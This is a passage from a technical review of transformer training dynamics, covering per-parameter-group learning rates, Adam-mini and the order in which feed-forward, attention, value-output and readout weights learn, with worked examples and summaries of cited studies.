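Most of the improvement came from the feed-forward weights, which make up the largest part of the model. The query-key weights had the second-highest multiplier, but they and the value-output weights together contributed only 0.007 nats of improvement. Doubling the normalization learning rate worsened the result by even less, and that difference could be noise.

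These results are stronger evidence for raising most learning rates than for the exact order of the multipliers. The researchers compared only three sets of multipliers, all of which followed the sharpness order, and the set with the largest values worked best. They did not compare it with a run that gave every group except normalization the same multiplier, so the benefit may come mainly from no longer letting the normalization gains limit the learning rates of the other groups. When they repeated the tuning for Adam-mini, an optimizer described below, the best multipliers were 4 for embeddings, feed-forward and value-output weights and 1 for query-key weights. Training was again about twice as fast, although these multipliers do not follow the sharpness order.

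A later retest did not reproduce the speedup. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the sharpness-based rates with a well-tuned shared rate in LLaMA models. The shared rate did better at 60, 135 and 350 million weights, with a gap of 0.14 nats at 350 million, and the two performed equally well at 1 billion. Differences in method may explain some of this. The retest's candidate learning rates were up to five times apart, so it could have missed the best one. Its runs were also shorter, at about 20 tokens per weight compared with about 100 in the 237-million-weight runs above, and the original advantage often appeared only in the middle or late part of training.

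*One LR Doesn't Fit All* proposes setting each matrix's learning rate from its weights. The method multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, computes the eigenvalues of the result, and measures how heavy the upper tail of their distribution is. The paper treats a heavy tail, with a few eigenvalues far above the rest, as a sign of a well-trained matrix. Matrices with lighter tails get higher rates, up to five times the base rate. As a result, embeddings and feed-forward weights get high rates and attention weights get low ones. This method beat the shared rate at every size tested, and reversing the assignment made the 135-million-weight model much worse. The study updates the rates only during the first fifth of training, because the tail measurements change little after that.

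The sharpness-based and tail-based rules agree on embeddings but differ on the query-key weights: one sets a higher learning rate for them than for the feed-forward weights, and the other sets a lower one. Neither rule measures what each group still has to learn, because a heavy tail is not direct evidence that a matrix has finished learning, and flatness is not evidence that it has fallen behind.

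### How many separate rates a transformer needs

Curvature also helps explain why Adam works so much better than SGD on transformers. In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the full Hessian spectra of transformers and convolutional image networks were too similar to explain Adam's advantage. But when they computed a separate spectrum for each weight matrix or layer, the spectra were alike across the layers of a convolutional network and very different across the parts of a transformer. Their score for this variation was about 0.1 for two convolutional networks, 53 for BERT and 83 for GPT-2.

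The gap between SGD and Adam grew with the score. It also appeared in a network without attention once the researchers scaled its layers to make their curvature uneven. They present uneven curvature as one important cause of the gap among possibly several. In a pretrained GPT-2, the score was down to 19, and SGD eventually reached a similar loss to Adam in fine-tuning. The lower score is consistent with the lasting order that Wang and colleagues found, because the score compares the whole spread of curvatures in each part, while the order compares only averages.

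The 2026 thesis by Zhang, who led the earlier work, adds a theorem for quadratic losses whose Hessian splits into separate blocks. The number of steps gradient descent needs depends on the condition number of the whole Hessian, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest curvature. For a simplified Adam, the step count depends on the largest condition number of any single block, times a constant set by the starting point. The two-weight example has an overall condition number of 100, but each weight alone has a condition number of 1. In a simulated problem with an overall condition number of 5,000 and block condition numbers close to 1, the constant was at most 1,000 in at least two thirds of random trials, which makes Adam about five times faster. The theorem leaves out momentum and holds Adam's average squared gradient fixed at its initial value, so it covers only part of what Adam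 does in a real run.

If the differences lie mostly between blocks, Adam may not need a separate rate for every weight. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adam-mini* with an optimizer that averages the squared gradients within each block to set one rate for that block. They chose the blocks based on the Hessian of a small transformer. Query and key weights share a rate within each attention head, value, attention-output and feed-forward weights share one per output coordinate, and embedding and readout weights share one per token. By these rules, Pythia-1B would need about 330,000 rates for its billion weights.

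Adam-mini matched AdamW in models from 39 million to 13 billion weights while removing at least 99.9 percent of the separate learning rates. A coarser division, with one rate for each weight matrix, caused loss spikes in a billion-weight model. Adam must therefore correct for variation within the five block types as well as between them. Learning-rate multipliers for each type are useful when added to an optimizer that already handles differences between heads, coordinates and tokens, but they can't replace that optimizer.

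The same Hessian measurements support one part of the sharpness order. One percent of the way through training, Hessian entries for the value weights were about a million times larger than those for the query and key weights. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) also found that value weights dominated the curvature in a one-layer image transformer, both at initialization and after training. The softmax is the likely reason, because changing the value weights directly alters what attention writes into the residual stream, while changing the query-key weights only shifts attention between tokens, which matters little when the tokens carry similar content.

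Some recent models are trained without Adam on their hidden weights. According to Zhang's thesis, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 use a version of the Muon optimizer that treats each attention head separately. Muon updates each matrix as a whole and evens out the singular values of each step, so the learning-rate multipliers that work best with AdamW may not suit these models.

### Rates that change during the run

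The best multiplier for a group may also differ between the start and end of training. In *Decoupled Relative Learning Rate Schedules*, Ludziejewski, Małaśnicki and colleagues (2025) tuned one multiplier for the start and another for the end, with a smooth transition between them. They also did this for mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward block consists of several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses which expert handles each token. Their models had eight experts per layer and used one per token.

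| Component | Ordinary model, start | Ordinary model, end | Mixture of experts, start | Mixture of experts, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Readout | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Attention | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feed-forward or experts | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.125 |
| Router | none | none | 0.6 | 1 |

The end multipliers apply to a shared learning rate that has fallen to 6 percent of its peak in the ordinary model and 4 percent in the mixture of experts. In the ordinary model, the embedding's learning rate starts at 5 times the shared peak and ends at 0.036 times that peak.

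A router's assignment of tokens to experts often forms early in training and rarely changes afterwards. Ludziejewski and colleagues suggest that lower starting learning rates for the router and experts delay this and prevent early instability, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this explanation. In the largest mixture-of-experts model, the new schedule removed loss spikes that had occurred with the shared rate.

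The schedules sped up training by 17 percent in small ordinary models and 23 percent in small mixture-of-experts models. Without retuning, the same multipliers gave speedups of 9 percent in an ordinary model with 906 million weights outside the embedding and readout, and 14 percent in a mixture-of-experts model with 5.67 billion. These gains are far below the 92 percent that Wang and colleagues found in their 1.1-billion-weight model. One reason may be that Ludziejewski's baseline also had a tuned final learning rate, weight decay and initial weight size. Together with the 1.3-fold speedup that Mlodozeniec and colleagues found at a similar scale, these results suggest that a gain of roughly 10 to 30 percent is a safer expectation for a large, well-tuned model.

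### Where curvature and width agree

Both arguments support a higher learning rate for the embedding, as do the tuned schedules. The width rules keep the embedding's rate constant as width grows while lowering the rate for hidden weights, and the embedding has the lowest estimated curvature of any group. Ludziejewski and colleagues also found that the embedding was the only component whose best multiplier increased with model size, and only at the start of training. This fits the width theory, which is derived for the first steps of training.

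μP and the sharpness-based scheme conflict over the learning rate for normalization gains. μP keeps this rate constant as models widen, as it does for the embedding, but the gains are by far the sharpest group. If the gains train at a sixth of the feed-forward rate at width 256, as in the sharpness-based scheme, then by width 4,096 μP would have cut the feed-forward rate sixteenfold and left the gains' rate unchanged. The gains would then train 2.7 times as fast as the feed-forward weights. Wang and colleagues kept the ratio at one sixth for all their models, which ranged in width from 768 to 2,048.

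The two arguments may conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of movement. Average sharpness describes the effect of moving one weight alone, while the width argument concerns a step in which all n weights feeding an output push it the same way. As in the example of 1,000 weights and their sum, a joint step by the hidden weights meets much more curvature than their average suggests. A gain multiplies only one coordinate, so there is no such sum within its own layer. Gains could therefore be sharp individually and still tolerate a constant learning rate as the model widens. None of these studies measured the curvature along actual Adam steps at several widths, which the comparison requires. The answer may matter little in practice, since Kalra and Barkeshli found that lowering the gains' learning rate in μP made almost no difference.

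### Whether flat groups learn later

Adam largely removes the delay that plain gradient descent causes for flat weights. If both weights in the two-weight example start at 1 and move by 0.01 per step, both reach zero after 100 steps. They then bounce around zero, and a bounce of 0.01 raises the loss by up to 0.005 for the sharp weight but only 0.00005 for the flat one. The flat weight could therefore have taken steps ten times as large and reached zero after 10 steps, and its bounces would have raised the loss no more than the sharp weight's do.

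A flat weight learns later under Adam if it starts farther from its optimum. If the sharp weight starts at 1 and the flat weight at 10, each contributes 50 to the loss. At 0.01 per step, the sharp weight needs 100 steps and the flat one needs 1,000. Whether flat groups lag in a real transformer therefore depends on how far their weights must move, which a sharpness estimate doesn't measure.

The speedups don't show whether the flat groups had been behind. Wang and colleagues raised the rates after warmup. If the flat groups had been behind, the faster rates might have helped soon afterwards, but the advantage often appeared only from the middle of training onwards. However, faster rates also cause larger bounces, which could have hidden the progress until the learning rate fell. The researchers leave the cause open, and they didn't record when each group settled with or without its multiplier.

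A group of parameters can be flat and still learn early. The embedding is the flattest group, and Papadimitriou and Prince found that Pythia-12B's embeddings captured word similarity early in training.

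## Why feed-forward layers learn before attention patterns

The query-key weights are the flattest group in a transformer after the embedding, but unlike the embedding, they tend to learn late. This is mainly because they only determine which tokens get attention, and that can't lower the loss until the value-output weights copy something useful from those tokens.

Suppose an attention head gives position j a score s_j, which softmax converts into a share a_j. Let u_j be the amount by which the loss would fall, per unit of share, if the head copied the content at position j. Gradient descent then changes the score in proportion to

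$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(u_j - \bar u), \qquad \bar u = \sum_k a_k u_k$$

An attention score rises if the content at its position is more useful than the average of what the head copies now, and falls if that content is less useful.

In "The keys to the cabinet", a head that attends equally to all five tokens gives each a share of 0.2. If the value-output weights are zero, the head copies nothing, so every u_j is zero and no query-key weight gets a gradient. If the value-output weights have instead learned to copy grammatical number, u_j might be 1 for "keys" and, for simplicity, 0 for the other tokens. The average u_j is then 0.2, so the score of "keys" rises in proportion to 0.2 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.16, while each of the other scores falls in proportion to 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

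The value-output weights can start learning earlier because even a head that attends equally to every token passes them the average of all the tokens' vectors. Feed-forward weights receive an even more direct input, the vector at their own position.

Real models start with small random value-output weights instead of zeros, so their query-key weights get a gradient from the first step. But this gradient reflects whatever random content the head copies. Adam can turn even a tiny gradient into full-sized steps, so the query-key weights may move early without learning which tokens matter.

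### How an induction head works

Much of the research on this question uses tasks that require an induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Agent Rivera" and later reaches the word "Agent" again, an induction head raises the score of "Rivera". The mechanism takes two layers:

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "Rivera", it writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "Agent".

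2. A head in the second layer turns the final "Agent" into a query that matches positions whose previous token was "Agent". It therefore attends to "Rivera".

3. The value-output weights of the second head copy "Rivera" to the last position, and the readout raises its score.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no feed-forward blocks. After 50,000 training steps on part of the Pile, two heads in the first layer attend to the previous token and two in the second layer are induction heads.

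The second head can't find "Rivera" until the first has marked its position, and finding it doesn't improve the prediction until the value-output weights copy it correctly. A feed-forward block can learn that "the" often follows "to" without either of these steps.

### A common answer and an answer from context

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, designed a task in which the two kinds of learning compete. The vocabulary has N ordinary tokens and one generic token, which stands in for a word like "the". One ordinary token is the trigger, and each sequence has its own randomly chosen target. Whenever the trigger occurs, the next token is the target with probability 1 − α and the generic token with probability α. The sequence ends on the trigger, and the model must predict the next token.

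The model can predict the generic token just by detecting that the last token is the trigger, but it must use earlier tokens to predict the target, because the target changes from one sequence to the next.

The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 256 characters, with 65 ordinary tokens and α = 0.5, and froze the embedding and readout at their random starting values. Within about five steps, the model gave the generic token a probability close to 1. An induction head then developed more slowly, and the probability of the generic token fell to the correct value of about 0.5. When they removed the second feed-forward block from the trained model, the probability of the target rose to about 0.98. That block had evidently stored the generic token, while attention supplied the target. The induction head had also learned to skip places where the generic token followed the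 trigger.

Attention can store the generic answer too. In models without feed-forward blocks, the value weights learned both answers and kept the generic one in a small part of the matrix. The researchers could remove that part by discarding the matrix's smallest nonzero singular value. They proved this for a simplified case with two ordinary tokens. The usual split between feed-forward and attention weights therefore seems to depend on which weights get a clear gradient first.

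### The first gradient step

For their main proofs, Chen, Bruna and Bietti used a simpler model that adds the outputs of one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. The input at each position already includes the identity of the previous token, as if the first head of the induction mechanism had finished learning. All trainable weights start at zero, so the query-key weights don't change on the first step.

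Theorem 1 concerns the margin of the generic token, meaning its score minus the highest score of any other token. After one step of gradient descent, the two layers contribute margins of about

$$\text{feed-forward: } \eta_f\,\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{attention: } \frac{\eta_v\,\alpha}{N}$$

where η_f and η_v are the learning rates of the feed-forward and value weights. The attention margin is smaller by a factor of N because of what each layer receives as input. The feed-forward layer receives the trigger's vector in every training sequence, so each sequence strengthens the same association. The attention layer, which has no preferences yet, receives an average over the whole sequence. Each of the N ordinary tokens makes up about 1/N of that average. The overlap between the averages of two sequences is therefore roughly N × (1/N)², or 1/N, and what the value weights learn from one sequence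 has little effect on the next.

The theorem also bounds the random error that comes from training on a limited number of sequences. The table below uses α = 0.5, N = 1000 and sets both learning rates to 1. It lists the sample sizes at which the error bound falls below the margin, for sequences of 256 tokens and a 1 percent chance of failure. The unspecified constants in the bounds are taken to be 1, so only the rough ratio between the sample sizes is meaningful.

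| | Feed-forward layer | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Margin after one step | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Sequences needed | about 50 | about 27,000 |
| How the number needed grows | with the logarithm of N | roughly in proportion to N |

Raising the value weights' learning rate a thousandfold would make the margins equal but also multiply the random error by the same factor. The same reasoning suggests that Adam can't remove the delay entirely. Adam compensates for small gradients, but if a batch has too few examples, most of the value weights' gradient is noise.

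For common words, this shortage may be mild. A word like "to" probably occurs tens of thousands of times in each of Pythia's batches, while a rare name may occur once or not at all.

Theorem 1 compares how soon each layer can learn the generic answer. It doesn't cover the target, which depends on the query-key weights.

### How attention finds the target

Theorem 2 assumes unlimited training data and starts when the feed-forward layer has learned the generic answer. By then the value weights have begun to copy, so attending to a token raises that token's output score. After one more step, the query-key weights give higher attention scores to positions just after a trigger than to other positions, by at least the order of 1/N³. Among those positions, they give higher attention scores to ordinary tokens than to the generic token, by at least the order of 1/N⁴.

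The second preference is harder to explain, because the generic token is the right answer half the time when α = 0.5. Chen, Bruna and Bietti trace it to an early stage in which the model still underestimates the generic token's probability. The value weights then learn to treat every token in the context as weak evidence that the answer is the generic token. But the generic token appears in the text only α times as often as an ordinary token, so its link to the generic answer is weaker by that factor. This makes its content less useful than average, so its attention score falls, by the formula at the start of this section.

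With N = 1000, the guaranteed differences are on the order of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹², so softmax produces almost equal attention weights. The theorem establishes the direction in which attention starts to move, but a head would need many more steps, or a very high learning rate, to attend mainly to the target.

The trained two-layer model reached that state, and so did a model that first learned the task without generic tokens. The second model's induction head initially attended to every token that followed a trigger. When the researchers continued training with generic tokens included, the model again learned to predict the generic token within about five steps, and the head later stopped attending to it.

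### "The" and "Mary" in Pythia-1B

Chen, Bruna and Bietti looked for the same order in Pythia-1B, using 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier interpretability work had found that GPT-2 completes such sentences with a circuit of several attention heads, which copies the name that occurs only once. A model that used only the last word, "to", would predict "the".

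Pythia-1B predicted "the" from about step 10. It gave the two names almost the same probability until about step 1,000, although the indirect object's probability had started to rise after about step 500. It preferred the indirect object to both the other name and "the" only after about step 2,000. On the prompt "Madrid is located in", it similarly predicted "the" first and "Spain" later.

These dates are approximate because Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 8 and 16, or between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Warmup also makes the gap look smaller than it was. The learning rates of the first 10 steps add up to less than a twentieth of the peak rate, while those of the first 2,000 add up to about 1,285 times the peak rate.

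To test the feed-forward blocks' role, the researchers replaced some of the blocks' matrices with versions that kept only the largest singular values. At around step 14,000, this raised the probability of the indirect object from 2.3 to 12.3 times that of "the". For the Madrid prompt, the ratio of the probability of "Spain" to that of "the" rose from 0.16 to 11.3. The feed-forward weights were therefore favoring the generic answer, "the", at that point in training.

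This doesn't show that the feed-forward layers learned the prediction first. In the synthetic experiment, the embedding and readout were frozen, so only the layers between them could learn. In Pythia, the embedding and readout are also trained, and together they can predict "the" from "to" without a feed-forward block. The early prediction could therefore come mainly from the embedding and readout. A stronger test would reset each parameter group's step-16 weights to their initial values, one group at a time, and check which reset removes the prediction of "the".

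Diehl Martinez and colleagues found feed-forward activations slightly ahead of attention in their largest Pythia model, while Zhang and colleagues found no such lead in the singular values of GPT-2 and LLaMA weights. Neither study measured when a block first became useful.

If the order holds in large models, it should affect some safety-relevant features more than others. A model can often recognize an insult from a word or two, so a feature for insults could form before attention has learned much. Recognizing flattery may require comparing an answer with an opinion the user gave several sentences earlier, which the model can only do if attention has learned to find that opinion. This is an inference from the name-copying results, and none of these experiments tested it.

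### Query-key weights that stay small

Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, theoretically derived a similar learning order without assuming a particular recall task. They analysed a one-layer transformer that sorts sequences into two classes and starts with very small random weights. They expanded the loss in powers of the starting weight size. The first term that depends on the weights is a product of the value matrix and the two feed-forward matrices. The gradient for any one of these three contains the other two, so it has two small factors. The query and key matrices first appear in a term with five factors, so their gradients have four. With starting weights of 0.01, and ignoring constants and sums over the width, the gradients are about 10⁻⁴ for the value and feed-forward weights and 10⁻⁸ for the query and key weights.

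During the first stage, the value and feed-forward matrices therefore grow quickly and their rows line up with a common direction, while the query and key matrices hardly change. Once the other weights have settled, the query and key matrices begin to grow. A single channel comes to dominate them, so their effective rank falls towards 1.

Chen and Luo derive the slow start from the expansion, but they only assume that the query and key matrices stay small until the other weights settle. They call this assumption "key-query stunting" and use it to prove the fall in rank. The assumption held in experiments with a one-layer model on synthetic data and a two-layer model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In both, the query-key weights changed little at first and then reorganized while the loss was on a plateau.

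AdamW can offset differences in gradient size, but it didn't in the one-layer experiment. This may be because a gradient of 10⁻⁸ is no larger than Adam's usual ε, so Adam wouldn't enlarge it to a full step. The two-layer model had no normalization, which in a standard transformer would rescale small vectors before they reach the attention weights, so the delay could be shorter in a model like Pythia.

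Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, proved a result for models with several layers. Their transformers have attention, residual connections and a readout, but no feed-forward blocks. After s steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of η, starting from very small weights, the main terms are

$$W_{\text{readout}} \approx s\eta\, B, \qquad W_{\text{value}} \approx \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\, \Phi^\top B^\top, \qquad W_{\text{query-key}} \approx \left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\, Q$$

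B records which tokens tend to follow which, Φ records which tokens tend to appear earlier in the same text, and Q combines the two. A bracket with s above k is the number of ways to choose k of the s steps. The value weights depend on pairs of steps because the readout has to change before they get a useful gradient.

After 8 steps at a learning rate of 1/256, the three multipliers are about 0.03, 0.0004 and 0.00000008. By then, the readout has learned the most common word pairs, while the query-key weights have barely moved. With a context of 256 tokens, the theorem's error bound for the query-key weights is about 0.0001, far above the main term, so the theorem shows that these weights are tiny but not that they have the predicted structure. In experiments on natural text, Im and colleagues found that the trained weights closely matched their formulas, even after the early stage.

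In this model, the readout learns the simple word pairs that the feed-forward block learned in the noisy recall task. Both components have a direct path from the last token to the scores. The formulas are the same for every layer, so the bottom-up order that Diehl Martinez and colleagues found in Pythia would have to develop later.

### Attention learns in several stages

Once the query-key weights start to grow, they may not go straight to their final pattern. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a one-layer transformer without a feed-forward block on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The best strategy is for each position to attend to its own token, but attention approached that pattern indirectly.

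First the embedding and output weights lined up along one direction, set by token frequencies, while attention stayed frozen. Attention then grew, and every position began to attend to the most frequent token. In an experiment with four tokens, the most common of which made up 75 percent of the text, this happened between steps 350 and 550. Next, the embeddings of the rarer tokens shrank and changed, and these tokens attended less to the common one. Finally, small differences in frequency among the rarer tokens let the embeddings grow in a new direction, and the cycle repeated for the next most common token.

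They proved the main steps of one cycle for idealized data. They also trained the same simplified model on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. On WikiText, the token "continue" first attended strongly to the whitespace token, then less strongly, and eventually to itself. An early checkpoint of such a model would contain a clear attention pattern unrelated to how the finished model works.

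*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) describes a different sequence of stages in a simplified two-layer model. The model's two first-layer heads began by attending to all earlier tokens equally. Both then shifted to the previous token, and for a while the model predicted from word pairs. Later, one head shifted to the token two positions back, which let the model use the last two tokens together. Although the heads had the same architecture and training data, one reached its final pattern much earlier than the other.

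The order of learning can also affect whether a safety-relevant feature forms. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses how a small model learns to represent whether statements are true. In one part of the analysis, each sequence contains a subject with its attribute and then a second subject, whose attribute the model must predict. If the value matrix has already learned these facts, the gradient on true sequences shifts attention from the first pair to the second subject. This effect is stronger the longer the value matrix has trained.

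A model that doesn't attend to the first pair can't use it to estimate whether the text is reliable. This may explain why no truth representation emerged when every training sequence was true, but not why one still emerged when some sequences were false and attention was trainable.

### Training the layers in different orders

In the studies so far, the layers mostly train together, so the results can't show whether the order is necessary. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) trained the layers in different orders. In their main task, the model has to decide whether a sequence of any length contains a particular symbol, and it must learn from labelled examples which symbol that is. The model has one attention head and a set of output weights that serve as both the value matrix and the readout.

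They proved that training only the attention weights or only the output weights fails for at least some target symbols. Taking one step on attention and then training the output to completion also fails. But taking one step on the output, then one on attention, and then training the output further succeeds for every symbol. The first output step separates the target's weight from the others, which gives the attention weights a useful gradient.

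The table shows the average accuracy on new examples for four of the six tasks they tested, with 50 random seeds each.

| Order of training | Find one symbol | Recall from context | Even pairs | Find two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
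| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

When both layers trained together on the first task, the output weights began to separate immediately, while attention started to move at about step 31 and was nearly complete by step 127. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) proves a related result for one attention layer. If the first gradient step updates the readout, the query weights can align with the relevant signal on the second step, and the alignment improves with more data.

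The even pairs task, which is to recognize strings over a two-letter alphabet that begin and end with the same letter, is a partial exception. The output led only briefly under joint training. Attention then grew just as fast and reached its final state before the output did.

The order also mattered less in the task of finding two symbols, where training attention alone did about as well as the three-phase order. The model had four heads with random output weights, and Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads happened to favour a target symbol from the start, so their attention weights already had a useful gradient. Large language models have many more heads, so some of them may learn useful attention patterns early. The proofs cover only one layer and these experiments used small models, so it is unknown how much this weakens the order in a large model.

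### Changing the order with learning rates

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, changed the relative speed of the two sets of attention weights. In a one-layer model with idealized data, they showed that each set grows along a fixed direction, so one number is enough to describe its size. Until attention nears its limit, these sizes grow with time t as

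$$\mu_{\text{value-output}} \sim \log(1+t), \qquad \mu_{\text{query-key}} \sim \frac{\eta_{QK}}{\eta_{OV}}\,\big(\log(1+t)\big)^2$$

where η_QK and η_OV are the two learning rates. The query-key weights start more slowly because their rate of growth is proportional to the size of the value-output weights, which begin at zero. Later they can overtake. While both sizes are small, the underlying equations imply that the time this takes is inversely proportional to the query-key learning rate. A hundredfold higher rate would shorten the lag by a factor of 100, although the value-output weights would still have to move first.

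The ratio of the query-key rate to the value-output rate also affects the final attention pattern. In the simulations, the loss approached zero at every ratio tested, but nearly all attention went to the relevant tokens at a ratio of 100, while attention stayed almost uniform at 0.01. Fast value-output weights can solve the task using a nearly uniform average of the tokens, and once the loss is near zero, the gradient is too small to sharpen attention much. Language modelling may behave differently because its loss never gets close to zero.

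They also trained small transformers with AdamW on three datasets with annotations that mark the relevant words. SQuAD has questions about short passages, HateXplain has social media posts labelled for hate speech, and the third dataset tests subject-verb agreement, as in the cabinet example.

| Dataset | Increase in query-key rate | Test score | Examples with attention mainly on relevant words |
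|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20 times | 56.1 → 56.9 | 12.7% → 43.0% |
| HateXplain | 30 times | 55.7 → 56.9 | 0% → 43.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 100 times | 92.4 → 93.4 | 41.7% → 76.9% |

The SQuAD model had six layers and the other two had one. Test scores barely changed, but attention became much more selective. Removing important tokens also changed the probability of the predicted answer more than before, which Vashisht and Ramaswamy read as a sign of more faithful attention. But they caution that sharper attention doesn't necessarily explain a model's reasoning reliably. They measured only the finished models, so the experiments don't show how much earlier the attention patterns formed.

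Attention can even learn before the feed-forward block stores most of its facts. In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) analysed a model that learns facts about subjects from sentences that begin with an irrelevant context token. With a large learning rate for the first two steps, attention learned to ignore the context token almost completely, while the feed-forward block learned only the simplest association, which token usually follows the context token. The feed-forward block learned the facts afterwards, at a lower learning rate.

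This model has no value matrix to train. Attention copies the tokens' vectors directly, so useful content is available at the first training step. The irrelevant token is also especially disruptive because its vector is much longer than the others. The result therefore fits the explanation at the start of this section that query-key weights can learn early if the content they select is already useful.

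The closest test in large-scale pretraining is the sharpness-based scheme of Wang and colleagues, which gave query-key weights twice the learning rate of value-output weights. The researchers didn't record whether attention patterns formed earlier or became sharper.

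## The output matrix and the gap between what a model encodes and what it says

The embedding, attention and feed-forward blocks can affect a model's answers only through the readout, which is also still learning during training. He et al. investigated whether the readout's learning speed affects when a capability seems to appear. They compared hidden states and readouts across many checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2, then varied the readout's learning rate in small models. The learning-rate experiment is the most direct test so far of whether the learning speed of one parameter group can change when a capability appears.

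### Three sources of a change in a score

With h for the last hidden state and w for a token's readout row, the token's score changes between two checkpoints by

$$\Delta(h \cdot w) = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the readout row, and the third from the two changing together. The scores alone aren't enough to determine how much each term contributed.

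The choice between "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" depends on the margin, which is the score of "are" minus the score of "is". The margin is the dot product of h with the difference between the two rows, so it splits into the same three terms. Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one.

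| Row for "are" minus row for "is" | Margin after a plural subject, h = (1, 1) | Margin after a singular subject, h = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Early readout: (−1, 0.2) | −0.8, so "is" | −1.2, so "is" |
| Later readout: (−0.2, 1) | 0.8, so "are" | −1.2, so "is" |

With the early readout, the model always answers "is", which is right only for singular subjects, even though the second coordinate of the hidden state perfectly separates singular from plural. With the later readout, the same hidden states produce the right answer for both. The early checkpoint therefore encodes subject number, but its own readout doesn't use it to choose the verb.

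In real training, the hidden state changes too. Suppose that by the later checkpoint, the state after a plural subject is (1, 2). The margin then rises from −0.8 to 1.8. The hidden state contributes 0.2 of this 2.6 increase, the readout 1.6, and the joint term 0.8. If the readout had not changed, the margin would be −0.6 and the answer would still be "is".

### A probe, the native readout and swapped readouts

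He and colleagues measured availability with a linear probe that predicts whether the subject is singular or plural from the last hidden state, just before the readout. Their simplest grammar set has 320 prompts, which combine the singular and plural forms of 20 nouns with eight phrases such as "to the cabinet". No noun appears in both the training and test data, so the probe can't succeed by memorizing that "keys" is plural. Probes on the prompt's words alone, or on random numbers instead of hidden states, stayed near chance.

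For the other two measurements, they combined the hidden state of checkpoint t with the readout of checkpoint s:

$$m^{(t,s)} = h^{(t)} \cdot \left(w_{\text{correct}}^{(s)} - w_{\text{wrong}}^{(s)}\right)$$

This is the model's own margin when s equals t, and native expression is the share of prompts on which that margin is positive. When s differs from t, it is a readout swap, which changes the readout but keeps the hidden state fixed. The grammar set has equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, so a model that always prefers "is" scores 50 percent.

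Swaps are harder to interpret if the hidden states and the readout rotated together between the two checkpoints. This rotation doesn't change a model's own scores, but it makes its readout unsuitable for earlier hidden states. He and colleagues therefore repeated some swaps after rotating the borrowed readout to match the native one as closely as possible.

The cabinet example doesn't pass this check. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B's hidden state produces "is" with its own readout at that step and "are" with the final readout. Over all 320 prompts, the final readout raised accuracy from 80 to 92.5 percent, but accuracy was only 56.6 percent after rotation. The improvement depends on the final readout's orientation, so it is weak evidence that the early readout was lagging.

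Swaps had a clearer effect on ordinary next-token prediction. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, pairing Pythia-1B's earlier hidden states with its step-1,000 readout lowered the loss by 1.50 nats for the step-256 states and 0.15 for the step-512 states. But only 2.3 percent of the predictions were in English, which makes up about 97 percent of Pythia's training text. In English, the step-1,000 readout raised the loss of the step-256 states by 0.73 nats, and the best swap lowered it by only 0.05. Nearly all of the large gain came from the seven languages that use neither the Latin nor the Cyrillic script. Their tokens are probably rare in the training data, which could delay the learning of their readout rows, but the study can't separate the effect of rarity from that of script or tokenization.

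### When the readout reorganizes

To see when the readout itself changes, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its rows at 32 checkpoints. Unlike the crosscoders on activations, it needs no text, only the saved weights, and it covers every token in the vocabulary. It approximates the row of token v at checkpoint t as

$$\hat{x}_v^{(t)} = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} z_{v,f}\, D_f^{(t)} + b^{(t)}$$

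As in other crosscoders, a feature's strength z for a token is shared across checkpoints, while its direction D can differ at each one. A feature is active for a token only when its strength times the length of its direction exceeds a learned threshold, so features can appear and fade as that length changes during training. A hidden state that points along a feature's direction raises the scores of all the feature's tokens together, by an amount that depends on the direction's length.

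Pythia-1B's dictionary has 24,576 features, about 517 of which are active in an average row, and explains 86 percent of the variation in the rows. Replacing the real readout with the reconstructed one at the final checkpoint raised the loss by 0.23 nats, so the dictionary is a useful summary but misses some of what the readout does.

The researchers then combined six measures of change, including how much the directions grew, shrank and rotated between neighbouring checkpoints. Their score for a period of training is high only if all six measures are high. They shifted the six timelines against each other at random 200 times to test whether a peak could be a coincidence.

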